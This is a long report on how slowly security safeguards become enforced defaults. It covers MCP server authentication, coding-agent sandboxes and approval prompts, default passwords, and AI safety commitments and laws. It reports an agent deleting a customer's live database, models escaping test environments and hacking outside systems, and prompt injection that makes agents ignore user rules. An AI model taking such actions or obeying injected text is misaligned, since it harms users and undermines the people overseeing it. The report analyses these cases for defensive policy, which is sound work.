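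The Model Context Protocol (MCP) made it much easier to connect agents to outside tools. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* offered one standard to replace the separate code that developers had needed for each data source. A tool's owner runs an MCP server, a program that offers the tool in a standard form, and the agent's application contains a client that finds and calls it. The first ready-made servers covered services such as Google Drive, Slack and GitHub. Bucknall and colleagues cite a count of over 70,000 potential servers by February 2026, about 15 months after the launch. The internet took roughly two decades to reach that many connected computers. In December 2025 Anthropic gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body it had founded with OpenAI, Google and others.

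### Optional logins on remote servers

*Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (Willison, 2024) describes the first working version of MCP, which ran servers on the user's own computer. Remote servers, which clients reach over the internet, need more protection because they often give access to a user's accounts with other services. The original specification did not require remote servers to check who was connecting.

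In March 2025, the Model Context Protocol (MCP) adopted OAuth, a common method for giving an application limited access to an account without giving it the password. MCP's *Authorization* (2025) made using OAuth optional. In OAuth, the application sends the user to a login page, where the user signs in and agrees to the access. The login service then sends the browser back to the application's return address with a one-time code, which the application exchanges for an access token.

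OAuth normally requires a developer to register the application and its return address with each login service in advance. That is impractical when thousands of agents may connect to thousands of servers, so MCP recommended dynamic client registration, in which an application registers itself when it first connects. But anyone can register this way, including an attacker who gives their own return address. If the server doesn't check carefully and the user approves the request, the authorization code goes to the attacker.

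| Date | Change to the MCP specification | What stayed optional or allowed |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | First release | Remote servers without a login |
| March 2025 | Adds OAuth and recommends dynamic registration | Remote servers without a login |
| June 2025 | Servers must reject access tokens meant for other servers | Remote servers without a login |
| November 2025 | Prefers client metadata documents to dynamic registration | Dynamic registration, as a fallback |
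| July 2026 | Deprecates dynamic registration | Dynamic registration, until a later version removes it |

With a client metadata document, an application identifies itself by a web address that its developer controls. The document at that address lists the application's permitted return addresses, so an attacker cannot simply register a new return address under the same identity. Bucknall and colleagues explain that MCP moved away from dynamic registration because server developers often lacked the expertise to implement it safely.

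Six months after that change, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) published *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, which found that dynamic registration had gone badly. They used two search engines for internet-connected machines to find possible servers, then contacted each one to check that it used MCP. This left 7,973 live servers.

| How the server checks who is connecting | Servers | Share |
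|---|---|---|
| It doesn't | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| A fixed token or key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

Zhou and colleagues then looked for flaws in 119 of the OAuth servers. All 119 had at least one, and 96.6% had a flaw in dynamic registration. Some could let an attacker take over a user's account.

The 96.6% figure covers only 119 MCP servers, about 5% of those using OAuth and 1.5% of all live ones. The researchers chose only servers that supported dynamic registration, and they had to leave out 316 servers behind strict company access controls. The owners of those servers may be more careful. The figure is good evidence that developers struggled to implement this method, but it doesn't show how many servers an attacker could break into.

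The 40.55% comes from a much larger sample, but most of the open servers that the researchers examined were tests or demonstrations without sensitive data. One was a company's internal customer database, which let anyone read more than 5,000 records. MCP could reasonably require a login unless the owner declares the server public, since a server that offers only public information doesn't need one.

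According to WorkOS, which sells login software, authorisation was still optional under MCP's July 2026 specification, although remote servers "should" have it. Counted from March 2025, the default lag for a compulsory login has reached 20 months and has not ended.

The July release also kept dynamic registration working so that existing software would not break. Model Context Protocol (2026) promises at least twelve months between deprecating a feature and removing it, so dynamic registration will last until at least July 2027. Yet the same release broke existing software by removing the opening exchange between client and server, mainly to make large services easier to run, according to the announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Developers had ten weeks to test the change before the final version.

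The two changes differ somewhat, because replacing dynamic registration also depends on login services that other companies run. But the maintainers were evidently willing to break old software when the benefit seemed large enough.

A login doesn't protect users if the server itself is malicious. Bucknall and colleagues describe an unofficial server for the email service Postmark that behaved normally for 15 versions, then began secretly copying users' emails to an outside address.

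### The dispute over launch commands

Local servers have a different weakness. The agent's application starts each one with a command stored in a configuration file. MCP's official software development kits (SDKs), the ready-made code that developers build on, pass this command to the operating system without checking it. An attacker who can change the command can run programs with the application's permissions.

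In April 2026 OX Security, a company that sells code-checking tools, called this a critical flaw in MCP itself. According to OX's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains*, its researchers ran commands on six live commercial services. Some AI products let people add a server through a web page, so a command a visitor entered there could run on the provider's machine. In the product where OX first noticed the problem, the command ran even if the supposed server failed to start, according to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain attacks*.

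OX asked Anthropic to fix the SDKs. The SDKs could permit only certain commands, or start only verified servers whose authors had published a manifest describing how to launch them. OX argued that one change would protect every product built on the SDKs, whereas tens of thousands of developers, who are not security engineers, would not each find and fix the problem themselves.

Anthropic declined, and told OX that this was expected behaviour and not a valid vulnerability, because changing the file "requires explicit user permission". It later updated the security policy to warn developers to use local servers with caution and to say that they were responsible for securing the code. In practice, that responsibility falls on whoever builds the host application, the program that contains the agent.

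Others defended the design. ARMO, another security company, pointed out that Jupyter, a popular tool for data scientists, has started programs from configuration files since about 2015 without anyone calling it a critical vulnerability. According to Cantina, MCP also requires applications that install a local server with one click to show the exact command, label it as dangerous and get the user's approval.

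Anthropic's reply works for a desktop application, where the person who approves the command owns the computer, but not for the web services that OX tested. There, the visitor who enters the command may be the attacker, and the machine's owner never sees a prompt. The developers of those services were wrong to accept commands from visitors, but so many did that the SDKs should probably have made it harder. Leaving each developer to fix the problem was also slow. OX's report lists ten flaws in separate products and marks only three as patched.

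OX is less convincing about how easy its fix would be. Bucknall and colleagues note that requiring manifests would have stopped every existing local server from starting until its author published one. A list of permitted commands would break less, but OX found a product whose list attackers could bypass by giving a permitted program harmful options. The scale of the problem is also uncertain, because OX's figure of 150 million is a count of downloads and its figure of 200,000 vulnerable installations is an upper estimate.

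The SDKs' maintainers could have required manifests by default only in a new major version, and let developers turn the requirement off. New projects would have started with the protection, and developers of older servers would have had time to adapt. npm did much the same with install scripts three months later.

### Sandboxes and approval prompts in coding agents

Coding agents write and test software, so they need to run commands and change files. A sandbox limits the agent's access to files and the network, regardless of the model's output. An approval prompt shows the user a proposed action, which the user must approve or reject before the agent can proceed.

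In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) read the public documentation for 21 agent systems as of April 2026. They found that 16 let users set boundaries such as permitted folders, 15 could ask for approval during a task, and 14 let users write rules for the agent. A system counted even if the safeguard was off until the user turned it on.

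Three coding agents show how much the starting settings varied that spring:

| Agent | Protection | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Codex | Runs in an isolated container without network access | Blocks legitimate work that needs the internet |
| Anthropic's Claude Code | Asks before actions such as changing a file or running a command | Can interrupt one task dozens of times |
| Aider, an open-source agent | No sandbox | A mistaken or malicious command can reach the user's other files |

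Codex comes closest to Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe principle because the agent has no network access unless someone grants it. Even if a hidden instruction misleads the model, the agent will have trouble sending stolen data anywhere. But developers often need to download packages or read documentation, so they have a reason to allow network access.

Users can also turn the checks off altogether. The 2025 versions of Claude Code and Codex both had a start-up option for this, with "dangerously" in its name. Users see that warning and have to choose the option deliberately, so the checks can still count as enforced defaults for everyone else. "Always allow" buttons are more of a problem, because a user who only wants to finish the current task can remove a check for all later tasks.

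Poor settings can make a sandbox almost useless. In July 2025 an agent from Replit, a company that offers online programming tools, deleted a customer's live database during development work. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a sandbox that let the agent change live data. A sandbox with access only to a test copy would have protected the live database, even if the model had made the same decision.

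Rules written in ordinary language are even weaker. The coding agents Claude Code and Cursor read a file of instructions from the user, such as a request to leave certain folders alone. The model itself has to interpret and follow these rules, so an instruction hidden in a web page can cause it to ignore them.

### What 70 agent projects contain

A broader survey, *Architectural Design Decisions in AI Agent Harnesses* (Wei, 2026), examined the software around the model in 70 public projects, many of them much smaller than Codex or Claude Code. It recorded how each project isolated the commands it ran and what record it kept of security events.

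| Isolation | Share | Security record | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | None | 40% |
| A separate process | 45% | Basic text log | 35% |
| A container | 31% | Structured log of who did what and when | 20% |
| A WebAssembly sandbox, which grants specific permissions | 7% | Log designed to reveal tampering | 5% |

In total, 62% of the projects had no container or stronger sandbox. That includes the 17% with no isolation and the projects in the next row, which used only a separate process. A separate process gives partial protection, because it can usually read the same files as the program that started it. Missing logs don't make an attack easier, but they make it hard to work out afterwards what the agent did and whether someone had misled it.

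Wei found projects by searching for terms such as "AI agent" and "vibe coding", following references in earlier research, reviewing widely discussed projects and adding others related to them. Wei closed the list on 23 March 2026 and excluded very small projects and simple demonstrations. Of the 70 projects, 67 were open source. The sample is varied but not random, and each project counts equally regardless of how many users it has, so the percentages don't measure what share of agents in use lack isolation.

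The coding is also somewhat uncertain. AI agents helped search the projects' files, and human researchers made the final judgements. The researchers rechecked 15 projects and initially agreed on 94% of the entries. But some published figures are inconsistent. Wei reports that 89% of projects combined container isolation with structured safety controls, which is impossible if only 31% had containers. The simple shares in the table are probably more reliable than the figures on which features occur together, but they are best read as approximate.

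### When people stop reading the prompts

An approval prompt blocks an action until the user agrees, but it is a weaker default than it looks because people who see many prompts tend to start approving them without reading. This is known as approval fatigue. Wang and colleagues describe how a single request to reorganise a program's login code can produce dozens of prompts, one for each file change, command or outside call, nearly all of them harmless.

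Herley made the same argument about certificate warnings in web browsers. Wang and colleagues say users clicked through more than 90% of such warnings, but they cite a study of security analysts' views on alarms, so the figure is doubtful.

Approval fatigue makes a prompt a weak default, even if it is turned on for every user. Unlike a sandbox, a prompt protects less well when the user is paying less attention. Anthropic's reply to OX relied on the user approving a change to the configuration file. If people approve such changes out of habit, their approval is poor evidence that they accepted the risk.

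Each time a user chooses "always allow", they reduce the number of prompts but expand the agent's permissions. Only two of the 21 systems, Cursor and OpenClaw, had any way to narrow those permissions again. OpenClaw is an open-source assistant that can manage a user's files, email and calendar.

It would be better for agents to ask for approval only before risky actions. An agent could read a file in the current project without asking, but would need approval to change the operating system. Wang and colleagues cite an experimental system of this kind, RTBAS, which stopped all the targeted attacks in its tests and reduced the agent's usefulness by only 2%. None of the 21 products had adopted it. An attacker who studied RTBAS might get past it, so these results don't yet justify removing other protections.

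Software could also learn to predict what the user would approve. In another experiment, language models predicted these decisions correctly 85.1% of the time. At that rate, they would get about six wrong in a task with 40 requests. Some of these errors would block harmless actions, but others could allow an action the user would have refused.

Wang and colleagues conclude that people have to stay involved in security decisions, partly because so many companies have independently chosen prompts and user settings. That popularity is weak evidence that prompts work, because they are also easy to build and move responsibility from the vendor to the user. The stronger argument for involving people is that some decisions depend on information only the user has. A model may recognize that a folder contains old reports but not know whether its owner still needs them.

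### Adoption gaps and research gaps

Some agent safeguards work well but remain optional or absent from many products. This is an adoption gap, the same kind of delay seen with S3's Block Public Access and npm's install scripts. A research gap exists when nobody has a safeguard that works reliably enough to turn on for everyone. Default lag measures only adoption gaps, because in a research gap there is no specific safeguard to recommend.

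| Problem | Safeguard | Type of gap |
|---|---|---|
| Strangers can use a remote MCP server | A login | Adoption |
| Attackers can abuse dynamic registration | Client metadata documents | Adoption |
| An agent's commands can reach the whole computer | A container or other sandbox | Adoption |
| Nobody can reconstruct what an agent did | A structured log | Adoption |
| Users approve actions without reading | Prompts only for risky actions, promising in tests | Some of both |
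| The model obeys instructions in outside text | Partial defences only | Research |

Pirch and colleagues found problems of both types when they tested OpenClaw and three similar agents, two of which particularly emphasise security. In all four, the software that controlled access to files ran with the same permissions as the software that handled incoming text. Operating systems have long separated these jobs so that a fault in one does not defeat the other, and agent developers could do the same. All four agents also put trusted and untrusted text into the same model input. That is harder to change, because an agent can't summarise an email without reading it.

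Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, an older flaw in which text typed into a web form could act as a database command. Developers solved SQL injection by sending commands and data to the database separately, so any website that still has the flaw has not adopted a known fix. Language models have no equally reliable way to separate instructions from data. Having a second model check the agent's actions can help, but the same hidden text may mislead that model too.

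Sandboxes, narrow permissions and logs are worth adopting without waiting for a complete fix, because they limit the damage even when the model fails to recognise an attack. Pirch and colleagues found that established operating-system techniques could reduce many of the weaknesses, though some things agents do are insecure by design.

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that cost, lack of staff and the difficulty of fitting a fix into existing systems can delay its adoption. The researchers interviewed more than 20 leaders and specialists from industry, government and civil society. Better systems for managing agents' permissions ranked third in importance among the priorities these experts identified. The researchers disclosed that two of the companies involved in the study sell related services, and outside reviewers checked the work for bias.

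Prompt injection may change faster than older security problems. Bucknall and colleagues compare it with phishing, which exploits people's fairly stable susceptibility to scams. Developers replace AI models every few months, so a defence that works on one model may fail on the next, and a new model may resist attacks that fooled the old one. A company that runs a model on its own servers can give an improved version to both existing and new users. A reliable fix in the model could therefore have a much shorter enforcement lag than a change to MCP, which thousands of server owners would have to install.

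## From voluntary promises to legal duties, 2016 to 2026

In most of the cases so far, a vendor decided when to change its default. Governments can also set the date, as the White House did when it ordered federal websites to use HTTPS. Lawmakers have also turned advice about passwords on cameras, routers and other connected devices into enforceable rules. AI developers are at an earlier stage. In 2023 experts almost unanimously supported three practices: risk assessment before release, tests for dangerous capabilities, and outside audits. The European Union now legally requires the first two for the most powerful models, but outside audits are still mostly voluntary.

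### Default passwords and the Mirai attacks

Makers of cheap cameras, video recorders and routers often gave every unit of a model the same password so buyers could log in for the first time. Many buyers never changed it. In June 2013 US-CERT, the US government's computer emergency team, advised owners to change these passwords and manufacturers to give each device its own.

Three years later, the malware Mirai took over devices that still had factory passwords:

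1. An infected device tries internet addresses at random, looking for other devices that accept remote logins.
2. It tries usernames and passwords from a list of about 60 factory settings.
3. If one works, it sends the address and password to the attackers' server, which installs Mirai on the new device.
4. The new device joins the search and waits for an order to flood a target with traffic.

The Mirai malware controlled about 600,000 devices at its peak. On 21 October 2016 attackers used it against Dyn, a company that ran part of the domain name system, and many Americans could not reach sites such as Twitter and Netflix. Restarting a device removed Mirai, but another infected device could reinfect it within minutes unless the owner changed the password, which some models did not allow. Ruohonen describes the attacks as an alarm for the whole computing world.

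California acted first, with a law signed in September 2018 and in force since January 2020. It requires devices to have "reasonable" security. A device that accepts logins from outside the home network meets that standard if it has a unique password or makes the user set a new one before first use. Only public prosecutors can enforce the law.

Britain began with a voluntary code for connected devices, which the government published in October 2018 with "no default passwords" as its first guideline. Parliament passed a law in 2022, and since 29 April 2024 each connected consumer device must have either a unique password or one that the user chooses. Manufacturers may not number the unique passwords in sequence. The law exempts some products, including laptops and medical devices.

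| Rule | In force | Maximum penalty | Time since the 2013 advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's device law | January 2020 | None set in the law itself | About 6½ years |
| UK product security law | April 2024 | £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher | Almost 11 years |
| EU rules for wireless devices | August 2025 | Set by each member state | About 12 years |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | December 2027 | €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | About 14½ years, if on schedule |

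Little public evidence shows how many manufacturers comply. British law makes them supply a statement of compliance with each product, but they write it themselves and nobody has to inspect the device first. The size of later attacks is also a poor measure of compliance. Aisuru, a network of hijacked devices descended from Mirai, launched record-breaking attacks in 2025, but it spread largely through software flaws, which unique passwords do not fix.

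None of these laws requires anyone to repair or replace devices already in people's homes. So although the default lag has an end date in each place, the enforcement lag lasts until the old devices wear out.

### Europe's wider duty and the American pledge

The Cyber Resilience Act goes far beyond passwords, requiring almost any hardware or software that connects to a device or network to reach EU customers in a secure default configuration from 11 December 2027. The main exception is a product made to order for a business that has agreed otherwise. Products already on the market by that date are exempt unless the manufacturer substantially changes them. But since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report flaws that attackers are exploiting, even in older products.

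The EU had planned to start its narrower rules for wireless devices in August 2024, but postponed them by a year because the technical standards were not ready. The European Commission later accepted the standards, but manufacturers cannot use them as proof of compliance for devices that let buyers skip setting a password.

The United States relied on a voluntary pledge, Secure by Design, which its cybersecurity agency, CISA, launched with 68 software companies in May 2024. More than 250 had signed by early 2025. They promised to work towards seven goals within a year, including fewer default passwords and wider use of MFA. Each company could decide how to measure its progress and faced no penalty if it made none.

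That makes the results hard to total. Amazon, Microsoft and Google signed at the launch and extended compulsory MFA over the following year. But Amazon had announced its rule in 2023, and Microsoft announced its own around the time of the launch, so the pledge may have added little. The two officials who led the programme left CISA in April 2025.

### What experts agreed on in 2023

For AI developers, the best starting point is a spring 2023 survey reported in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*. Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) asked 92 specialists from AI companies, universities and civil society what the leading AI companies should do. The 51 who replied rated 50 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

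| Practice | What it involves | Respondents who agreed | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment before release | Working out what harm a model could do before offering it to users | 98% | 1.9 |
| Dangerous-capability tests | Checking whether a model could, for example, help someone make a weapon | 98% | 1.9 |
| Third-party model audits | Having outsiders examine the model | 98% | 1.8 |

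The researchers chose respondents for their expertise and availability rather than at random, and people who already work on AI safety may be unusually keen on safety practices. The respondents also agreed with nearly everything, with 85% supporting each practice on average. But employees of AI companies were more favourable (an average of 1.54 across all the statements) than academics (1.16), so outsiders were not pressing these ideas on a reluctant industry.

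May 2023 is a reasonable recommendation date for all three practices, though none was new. The researchers took many of their statements from what individual companies already did or planned to do. They also described the usual path for such practices, in which companies experiment, a best practice emerges, standards bodies write it down, and lawmakers adopt it.

*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) reports that several experts saw value in third-party audits before release but pointed out that many risks had no standard test. An audit could also be biased or flawed, and testing before release might not predict what a model would do in the real world. By the distinction drawn for AI agents, audits therefore face both an adoption gap and a research gap.

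### Promises from 2023 to 2025

Some companies wrote their own rules. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December. In roughly the same way, each company named dangerous capabilities, tested its models for them, and promised stronger safeguards once a model reached a set threshold.

Governments then asked more companies to make promises. In July 2023, seven companies made eight commitments to the White House, the first of which was to have both employees and outsiders test their models for dangerous capabilities. Eight more companies joined in September, and the White House (2024) announced Apple as the sixteenth in July 2024. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including some from China, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, promised to publish safety frameworks by February 2025 and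 not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below the limits they had set. At least twelve companies had published a framework by the end of 2025.

A company can loosen a framework it wrote itself. In April 2025 OpenAI added to its framework that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Anthropic had promised to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind, whatever its competitors did, but it dropped that promise in February 2026. Both companies had a serious reason, since a pause by one careful developer could leave the field to less careful ones. But these promises fell short of an enforced default, which has to hold under competitive pressure.

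### How companies scored against their promises

The most detailed check covers the 2023 White House commitments. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and searched each company's publications up to the end of 2024 for answers. A company earned a point only if it had published enough evidence. Two researchers scored every answer separately and agreed on 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest.

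The average company scored 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%), and Apple came last with 13%. Scores depended heavily on the promise:

| Promise, or part of one | Result |
|---|---|
| Describe what the company's models can do | All 16 companies |
| Mark AI-made sound and images | 92% on average, or 84% among the eight companies whose models make them |
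| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% on average; eight companies scored zero |
| Protect model weights from theft | 17% on average; eleven companies scored zero |
| Test for every type of risk named in the commitment | 2 of 16 (OpenAI and Anthropic) |
| Share non-public safety information with the government | 2 of 16 (OpenAI and Anthropic) |

The study also gives 22.9% as the average score for protecting weights, but the average could not have been above 21%, because eleven companies scored zero and none of the other five had full marks.

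A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence, and a company might protect its weights well without describing how. Some of the commitments also didn't fit several signatories well, since those companies mostly use other companies' models. Still, every company published what its models could do, which helps to sell them, while few published evidence of the work that customers do not see.

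Wang and colleagues also can't show that the promises changed anything. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, against 45% for the eight that joined two months later. The researchers suspect that the commitments already suited the first group's business better.

A second scorecard covered dangerous-capability tests more directly. In the summer of 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter AI rules, asked a panel of experts to grade seven developers. Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported substantial testing for capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping with biological weapons. Two years earlier, 98% of the surveyed experts had supported such tests.

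### The first binding rules

In October 2023 President Biden issued a binding order that required developers of the largest models to report the results of their safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, and AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists it as defunct in its entry *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*. The voluntary commitments of 2023 remained in place because nobody cancelled them.

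In September 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required outside audits. A year later he signed a narrower law, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. According to Bloomberg Law's *Newsom Signs First-in-US AI Safety Disclosure Requirements* (2025), it covers developers whose models take more than a set amount of computing power to train, and those with annual revenue above $500 million have to disclose more. These larger companies must publish and follow a safety framework. Before releasing a model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessment and say how far outsiders were involved.

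SB 53 therefore turns a company's own promises into legal duties, but lets the company decide most of what it promises. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) defend this approach in *Trust but Verify*. They argue that AI changes so quickly that a detailed rule could soon be useless, while waiting could leave the public exposed. They want the law to first produce evidence about risks that later laws can use. They add that California still has to strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure the state gets enough information about serious incidents.

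The European Union went further with its AI Act, which since 2 August 2025 has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, including by deliberately trying to make them misbehave, and to assess and reduce serious risks. Developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply. The European Commission could not impose fines until August 2026, so the duties had little force in their first year. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing another part of the Act, on high-risk uses such as hiring, but the proposal did not change the dates for these duties.

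A code of practice explains how developers can comply with the Act. It calls for independent evaluation before release, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer cannot find a qualified evaluator. Signing is optional, and Meta refused, but the Act's duties still apply to Meta.

In July 2026, Illinois passed the first American law to require outside audits of AI developers. From January 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The auditor checks whether the company has followed the law and whether its internal controls work. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the company must publish a redacted version and send the report to the state.

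| Measure | Binding? | Who is covered | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | No | 16 companies | None |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | No | 16 companies at first | None |
| EU AI Act, from August 2025 | Yes | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models offered in the EU | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53, from January 2026 | Yes | Developers of very large models, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | $1 million per violation |
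| Illinois law, from January 2027 | Yes | Mainly developers of very large models with revenue above $500 million | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| White House accord, September 2026 | No | Six companies | None |

The American fines are small. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million, and the leading developers take in many times more. The laws may still work through publicity and lawsuits, but a company that wanted to release a profitable model early could afford the fine.

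SB 53 also has gaps. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the law did not apply when an OpenAI model hacked outside systems, and that state senator Scott Wiener, the law's main author, considers this a mistake. Much of the law concerns catastrophic risk, which California defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident. A model can break into a database and cause harm far below both thresholds.

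### How far the three practices have come

In the EU, risk assessment and dangerous-capability tests became a legal duty for new models two years and three months after the survey. For older models, the enforcement lag will be four years and three months if the EU keeps to its timetable. Both periods are shorter than for default passwords, where the first law took about six and a half years. However, the EU's duties apply only to models offered there, so these safeguards are not yet a default everywhere.

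The outside audits of models that the experts supported are not yet a legal duty. The Illinois audit requirement will start about four years and eight months after the survey, but its auditor will examine whether the developer has met its obligations, and could find that it has without testing the model. The EU's code comes closer to what the experts wanted, but it is voluntary and has two exceptions.

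Other governments are still preparing. DLA Piper (2026) describes a draft federal bill under which the US government would license auditing organisations, and a Virginia law that requires officials to study the same idea. In September 2026 Newsom signed two more California bills. According to CIO Dive, one sets out how outside organisations can assess AI systems, and the other creates a state register of auditors with standards for their independence. These measures address the experts' worry about flawed and biased audits, and it makes sense to settle who is qualified before requiring every developer to hire an auditor.

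### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Microsoft and Amazon, which had signed the 2023 commitments, did not sign the accord.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of checks. Each company should have controls that monitor its models during training and use, an internal team that checks those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator who assesses whether they work, and an independent board committee that oversees the other three layers. The controls should also stop models from breaking into other systems. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all recently disclosed cases in which a model went beyond its test environment.

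The accord originally had no dates. The companies and the White House agreed on some on 3 December, as Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports:

| What each company agreed to do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Appoint an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Publish a timetable for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
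| Adopt minimum standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to have a board committee meet and check compliance | 31 January 2027 |

Having outside auditors at six of the largest AI companies a year before the Illinois requirement starts would be a real advance. But the deadline is only for hiring the auditors, and Stan points out that they have no deadline to finish. The agreement is also voluntary. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

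The accord repeats some weaknesses of the 2023 commitments. Wang and colleagues had recommended that future promises state exactly what counts as meeting them, and that companies report publicly on what they have done, for example after six months. The new deadlines are easier to check than the 2023 promise to "empower" a safety team. But each company sets its own minimum standards, and the auditors report to its board, whereas in Illinois the public will at least see a redacted report.

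Government checks before release are voluntary as well. Under an order from June 2026, developers can give US security agencies up to 30 days to examine their most capable models, but the agencies cannot block a release, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). The experts surveyed in 2023 were lukewarm about telling a state body before release, which was among the five practices they supported least, with an average rating of 0.9.

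### The case for voluntary rules

The companies' best argument for voluntary measures is that they understand their models better than legislators do and can change a test in weeks, while amending a law can take years. Voluntary measures also let companies try different methods before one becomes compulsory, which matters because many of the risks have no standard tests. Making an untested practice compulsory can go wrong, as it did when employers forced staff to change their passwords every few months.

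Companies also object to facing a different law in each state. MLex (2026) reports that the big AI companies and Newsom want national standards, but Congress has not passed any. The White House has proposed a framework that would override state AI laws, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026). If Congress adopted it without equivalent federal duties, SB 53 and the Illinois audit requirement could be overridden before any audits began.

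Critics reply that self-regulation has proved insufficient for serious risks. *Building Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Mollett and colleagues, 2024), written by employees of the software company Red Hat, makes this argument from within the industry. It adds that security usually lags years behind a new technology until a major incident forces the industry to act. Other critics say that companies use their influence to weaken the alternatives to self-regulation. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that SB 53 lost safety and liability provisions after technology companies lobbied against them.

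If voluntary rules worked well, companies would by now have published good evidence that they were keeping their more burdensome promises. The scores show that most had not, which supports the critics. The argument about speed is a good reason to keep detailed test methods out of the law, but a much weaker reason to make testing optional or to let a company decide whether outsiders may check the results.

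Requiring companies to publish their safety plans and then follow them partly addresses both concerns. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, calls compulsory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. California's attorney general and a state senator want to go much further and have proposed "speed limits" on AI development, according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails*, but their bill is not yet law.

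## What shortened the lag, and how long AI safeguards published now may wait

Laws and voluntary accords are only two of the ways a safeguard can stop being optional. Comparing the dated cases shows roughly how long the change usually takes and what tends to come just before it. We can use that to guess how long AI safeguards published in late 2026 will take to become enforced defaults.

### Nineteen cases side by side

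The table leaves out a few changes, such as the MFA rules at Snowflake and Google Cloud, because the first advice to adopt the safeguard has no clear date. "On upgrade" means that existing users get the default only when they install a newer version.

| Safeguard | Recommended | Default for new users | Binding on existing users | Default lag | Enforcement lag | What came before the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
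| npm blocks dependencies from Git | February 2026 | July 2026 | On upgrade | At least 5 months | Depends on upgrades | Shai-Hulud worm |
| PyTorch's restricted loader | Late 2022 | January 2025 | On upgrade | Just over 2 years | Depends on upgrades | Half a year of warnings to developers |
| Risk assessment and dangerous-capability tests in the EU | May 2023 | August 2025 | August 2027, as planned | 2 years 3 months | 4 years 3 months, as planned | AI Act |
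| pnpm waits before using new releases | 2020 to 2023 | April 2026 | On upgrade | 2½ to 6 years | Depends on upgrades | Shai-Hulud worm |
| MFA for Microsoft's business customers | 2014 to 2017 | About 2020 | Azure administrators by 2026; others not yet | 3 to 6 years | 9 to 12 years for administrators | Years of low voluntary use |
| 2FA for PyPI publishers | 2019 | 2023 | January 2024 | About 4 years | 4 to 5 years | Funding for a security engineer |
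| Block Public Access for S3 | November 2018 | April 2023 | Not yet | 4 years 5 months | 8 years so far | Repeated data leaks |
| Unique device passwords in California | June 2013 | January 2020 | Old devices exempt | About 6½ years | No end date | Mirai attacks |
| pnpm blocks install scripts | March 2016 | January 2025 | On upgrade | Almost 9 years | Depends on upgrades | Attack on Rspack; Bun's example |
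| npm blocks install scripts | March 2016 | July 2026 | On upgrade | At least 10 years 3 months | Depends on upgrades | Shai-Hulud worm; pnpm's example |
| DMARC for bulk email | 2012 | February 2024 | February 2024 | 12 years | 12 years | Google and Yahoo acted together |
| HTTPS warnings in Chrome | 2014 (or 2010) | October 2026 | October 2026 | 12 (or 16) years | 12 (or 16) years | Unencrypted sites had become rare |
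| Ray's login token | November 2025 | Not yet | Not yet | 1 year so far | 1 year so far | Planned for version 2.61 |
| Logins for remote MCP servers | March 2025 | Not yet | Not yet | 20 months so far | 20 months so far | No date set |
| Outside audits of AI models | May 2023 | Not yet | Not yet | 3½ years so far | 3½ years so far | Illinois starts a narrower audit in 2028 |
| Safetensors | September 2022 | Not yet | Not yet | 4 years so far | 4 years so far | No date set |
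| Version 2 of Amazon's metadata service | November 2019 | Not yet | Not yet | 7 years so far | 7 years so far | No date set |
| 2FA for all npm publishing | October 2017 | Not yet | Not yet | 9 years so far | 9 years so far | GitHub aims for January 2027 |
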